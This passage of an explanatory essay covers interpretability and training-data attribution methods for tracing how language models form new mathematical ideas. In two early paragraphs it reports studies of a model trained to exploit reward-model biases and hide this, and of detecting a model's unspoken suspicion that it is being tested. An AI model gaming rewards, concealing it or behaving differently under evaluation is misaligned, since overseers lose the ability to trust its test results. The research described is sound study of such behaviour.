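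In that test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained partly on made-up documents about an Oxford study. The study supposedly listed biases in the reward models that grade a language model's answers during training. Haiku had learned to exploit these biases and hide this. The autoencoder's training text did not mention the study, but some of the autoencoder's descriptions of Haiku's activations named it. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the broader idea of reward-model bias, so the choice of layer matters.

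However, the autoencoder started as a copy of this version of Haiku, so it already had the study in its weights. A model's weights don't change when it forms an idea in the middle of a proof, so a copy would have to describe the idea from the activation alone, which is probably much harder.

The argument from names is therefore weak when a new concept combines familiar ones, because a phrase can describe the combination. It is stronger when a model changes a rule, because familiar words may then mislead. For example, researchers who read "multiplication" from a model's internal state could not tell from that word that the model had stopped assuming that a × b = b × a.

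### One invention, thousands of sums

A probe needs a contrast set, a collection of inputs that differ in whether the concept is present. A short program can produce one for the number 21. With whole numbers below 10,000, it can write 9,979 subtractions that give 21, from 21 − 0 to 9,999 − 9,978, and far more that don't. A newly invented concept, however, may appear in only one solution to one problem.

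A probe trained on few examples can seem to work without having learned the concept. If an activation has 4,000 numbers, a simple probe can almost always fit 40 examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Similarly, many candidate directions in AlphaZero fitted only a single position.

A concept only has to be invented once. After people understand it, they can write hundreds of problems that use it and hundreds that don't. They may need fewer, since Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of prompts to find a direction that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of being tested.

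This is a strong objection, and it makes a retrospective test possible. The objection's weakness is that Sonnet already had the concept of being tested. Problems written after a discovery can show how a model represents an idea that someone has explained to it. The model may have represented the idea differently while still forming it, so the probe could miss it.

### No answer key

Researchers can score an explanation only if they have something to compare it with. In arithmetic, they know which intermediate value to expect, because 4 + 17 is 21 whatever the model does. They have no such answer for what a model was representing internally when it started using number fields. The model's own account may be unfaithful, and a mathematician's reconstruction may describe steps that the model never took.

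Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced the same problem when they tried to detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested but did not write this down. They acknowledge that a model's beliefs cannot be observed, so they measured how often the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned a test and checked whether that frequency changed in the expected direction.

The descriptions mentioned a test in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%) and in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations. Making the questions in eleven evaluations more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. Strengthening the model's internal representation of being tested raised the measure, and weakening it had the opposite effect.

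Researchers could test claims about a discovery in a similar way. If a model was already considering number fields at some point, suppressing its representation of them should make it turn to them less often. This prediction could fail, so researchers can score the explanation without access to the model's thoughts. But the results would support comparisons better than absolute claims. In one evaluation, the autoencoder detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it.

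Inventing a concept also differs less from arithmetic than it seems. Arithmetic determines which values a model should reach but not which algorithm it should use, and researchers still disagree about how models add.

### Many tokens, many attempts

An attribution graph explains how a model produced one token, but a discovery can involve thousands of tokens, dozens of runs and months of conversation with a person. Even a graph for every token the model produced would not explain the person's suggestions.

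Chance also plays a part, because the software draws each token at random. A graph may help explain why the model gave "number" a probability of 2%, but nothing in the activations explains why the software drew it. A lucky draw becomes more likely with repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the right idea, 650 independent attempts have a 48% chance of finding it at least once.

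On the other hand, most of the text may not matter. If a few sentences determine the direction of a proof, researchers can find them by resampling and use the resource-intensive circuit tools only on those sentences. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines such a moment as a point at which the model abandons its first strategy for a qualitatively different one that improves its performance. *AhaPro* (2026) looks for similar moments in rebus puzzles, which people often solve only after giving up their first interpretation. It treats the model's written reasoning as observable output, without assuming the reasoning is faithful.

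The change inside a model that leads to a new strategy may happen before the sentence where the strategy appears. Probes could help find that earlier change, but they may be less reliable in long solutions. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used probes to estimate how far a model had got through its reasoning, and the signal weakened as the reasoning got longer.

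Length is therefore a problem mainly because it adds work, which better tools could reduce. Chance and human suggestions are harder limits because their explanation lies outside the network.

### New compared with what?

Calling an idea new means comparing it with earlier ideas. An activation describes a model's state at one moment, and that state could be the same whether the model is recalling an idea from an obscure paper or forming it for the first time. If so, researchers can't tell from activations alone that an idea is new.

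Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* comparing sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl deserves credit for the comparison unless someone had just led her to it in conversation. Similarly, whether an idea is new to a model depends on the model's training data and prompt, while whether it is new in history depends on the whole literature, including papers the model never saw. Posner and colleagues, discussing scientific discovery, point out that interpretability is about the model and not the world.

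Interpretability may still help distinguish recall from construction. In the Dallas experiment, the model identified Texas before answering "Austin", which is evidence that it had not just recalled a memorised answer. If researchers saw a model combine several parts into an idea, they would have similar evidence that it had not copied the idea whole. But the model might have learned how to combine those parts from a document, so they would still have to examine the training data.

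### Estimating the influence of a document

The simplest check is to search the training data for the idea. A search can find a document that states it, but can't show that the document affected the model. The search may also miss the same idea in different notation.

Training-data attribution asks how the model's output would have changed without a particular document. The exact way to find out is to remove the document and train the model again, which is impractical for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model. It calculates how the weights would shift if the document counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would change the output:

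influence of x on f = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(x)

Here L(x) is the model's loss on document x, and f is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer. The gradient, ∇, measures how much a quantity changes for a small change in each weight. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the overall training loss curves in each direction, which affects how far the weights would move. If the influence is positive, counting the document more heavily in training would make the answer more likely.

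Suppose a model consists of one number, which training sets to the average of three documents with values 1, 2 and 6. The model's output is then 3. If the loss is half the squared distance, H is 1 and the third document has an influence of 3. Each document has a weight of one third, so the estimate is that removing the third document lowers the output by 1, to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 actually gives 1.5.

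The estimate has the right direction but the wrong size, because the formula assumes a small change and the example removes a third of the data. With 1,000 documents, the estimated change would be off by only about 0.1%. For large models, H is also far too big to compute, so researchers have to approximate it.

### Documents behind mathematical answers

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied influence functions to two language models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations.

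For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For reasoning questions, the researchers found the answer in the top 500 only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. They did find answers to reasoning steps in lower-ranked documents for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the answers were not simply missing from the sample.

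The influential documents often demonstrated a method, such as a formula for the slope of a line or code that calculates it. Documents that influenced the model's answer to one question also tended to influence its answers to questions of the same type with different numbers. Similar formatting explained part of this pattern, but the pattern was mostly absent for control questions that looked similar and required no reasoning.

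If even simple arithmetic draws on many documents that each contribute a little, an invention may have no single source. But it could also depend on one specialist paper, which Ruis and colleagues would probably miss because they searched only a sample of the training data. Ranking all the data for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining the model, so they used about 2.5 billion tokens. If a model's training data contained 5 trillion tokens, a random sample of that size would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including any particular document. They also ignored the fine-tuning data and treated attention as fixed.

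As a check, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then repeated the training with 2,000 of them removed. Accuracy fell to 38% when they removed the most influential examples, compared with 57% when they removed examples at random. This is good evidence that the scores identify data that matters, but the test involved fine-tuning on a much smaller dataset.

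### How reliable newer attribution methods are

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied methods that estimate a training example's effect by following the actual sequence of training steps. They compared the estimates with the results of leaving the example out of one step and repeating the rest of the training. Existing methods assumed a simpler training procedure than developers now use. Correcting this for Llama 3.2 1B raised the correlation between estimated and real effects from 0.33 to 0.67 when each training step was small, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 when the steps were larger. Errors also grew with the amount of training after the example.

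In another test, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, knew that a skill was new to the model. They trained small models from scratch on web text and on arithmetic they had generated, which included multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying. Their main model, with 152 million parameters, still solved all 200 test problems of the missing kind, such as starting with 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3.

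The researchers estimated how each 512-token block of training text affected the model's performance on these problems. They checked the estimates by removing sets of blocks and retraining. Over four separate stretches of 100 training steps, the correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.86 to 0.99. But attribution failed over the full training run of a smaller model. The numbers grew so large that 45% of the scores overflowed, and after the researchers prevented this, the correlation was only about 0.2.

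Even accurate scores for individual blocks applied only to one training run. When the random seed or training settings changed, the rankings of the same blocks correlated at 0.09 at most. Results for whole types of data were more stable. The main model solved none of the 200 problems after worked examples were removed, but it solved 148 when the same amount of random data was removed instead. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so they may have taught the format as well as the arithmetic. Still, it may be possible to identify reliably what kind of text taught a model a skill, but not which document did.

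Methods that need less computation may make such tests easier. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) avoids calculating a separate gradient for every training example and reports strong agreement with models retrained from scratch. *Concept Influence* (2026) combines attribution with interpretability, and its definition lets researchers trace any behaviour they can express as a smooth function of the weights. In principle, that could include the output of a probe for a newly invented concept.

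Training data attribution methods can disagree, however. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type may give an incomplete picture, and that people could choose whichever method supports their claim. This would be a serious problem in a dispute over who deserves credit for an AI system's theorem.

### A new algorithm from a small network

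Researchers have extracted new mathematics from a network at least once. Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026) studied a transformer with only 339,716 parameters in *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A Dyck path has as many steps up as down and never goes below its starting level. The zeta map turns each Dyck path into another, and mathematicians already had several ways to compute it.

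The researchers trained the transformer on paths with 13 up-steps, of which there are 742,900. Its attention often started at the highest points of a path and then moved to lower steps nearby. A probe could read the height at each step with 84% accuracy, and blocking attention to the up-steps barely affected the results.

The researchers used these clues to find a new algorithm that starts at the highest peaks and works outwards, one level at a time. For the path UUDD, it reads the second U, which is the peak, then the steps on either side from right to left, D and U, and finally the last D. This gives UDUD. The researchers proved that the algorithm always gives the same result as the zeta map, apart from a convention about which way to read the path.

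The proof holds even if the researchers misunderstood the network, which seems to implement only a "fuzzy" version of the algorithm. Their work is a counterexample to the idea that interpretability can reveal only what people already know. But they had exact data, known answers and a familiar quantity to probe for, and they formulated the algorithm themselves. They found a new method by tracing a calculation, which is easier than tracing how a large model invented a concept.

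### Looking for an idea before its first mention

To trace an invention by a large model, researchers could start with the finished proof and look for earlier signs of its main idea. For the unit distance proof, the test might work as follows:

1. Define the idea, in this case letting the degree of the number field grow without limit.
2. Write passages that use the idea and similar passages about number fields of fixed degree. Train a probe to distinguish them, then test it on other writers' work.
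3. Run the model over the full text of the original session, including its private reasoning, and record the probe's output at every token before the idea's first mention.
4. Have the model continue many times from several of those earlier points, and count how often it reaches the idea.
5. Repeat the continuations with the probe's direction suppressed.

Researchers build the probe already knowing what they hope to find, which creates a risk of hindsight. Running the model over the finished text does not add to this risk, because attention is limited to preceding tokens, so later text cannot change earlier activations.

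The results of steps 3 and 4 would have to be read together:

| Probe signal before the first mention | Continuations that reach the idea | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Few | The idea arose as the model wrote it, perhaps through a lucky draw |
| Strong | Many | The model was already heading towards the idea |
| Strong | Few | The probe detects a related topic, or an idea the model seldom pursues |
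| Weak | Many | The text already points to the idea, or the probe misses the model's version of it |

If suppressing the direction also made the idea rarer without harming the rest of the model's work, that would be good evidence that the model represented the idea before writing it and used it. This variable explanation would not show how the model formed the idea or whether the idea was new. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) similarly treats a probe result as evidence only about timing unless a successful causal test supports it.

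Researchers tracing an idea are most likely to go wrong by mistaking the words the model is about to write for the idea itself. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. They examined Qwen3.5-4B just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate, and before it had named the right one. A probe identified the candidate the model was about to mention 97% of the time, but a similar probe identified the model's final answer only 22% of the time, compared with 19% by chance.

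A probe could read the final answer shortly before the model wrote it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens earlier, 39% four tokens earlier and 86% one token earlier. In a test on general-knowledge questions, with another model and a different type of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate, and Han and colleagues could not identify the reason. A retrospective test would therefore need a second probe for the next words, and a signal just before the concept's first mention should be treated as weak evidence.

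The finished proof can also lead researchers to look for the wrong concept. Mathematicians simplified the unit distance proof by using different towers of number fields, so a probe based on their version might test for a concept that the model never represented.

False alarms add up over a long transcript, and a researcher could mistake one for the first sign of an idea. Setting the threshold in advance and running the same probe on failed sessions would reduce this risk. Researchers would also need about 600 continuations from each point to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5% in how often the model reaches the idea.

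Researchers have used probes and resampling separately on simpler problems, but apparently no one has published a trial of the whole test on a real discovery. Only OpenAI has the weights and the full transcript for the unit distance proof. Outsiders could begin with models like those Lee and colleagues trained on arithmetic. These researchers would know which ideas were missing from the training data, and could train more models to see whether the same idea emerged in the same way.
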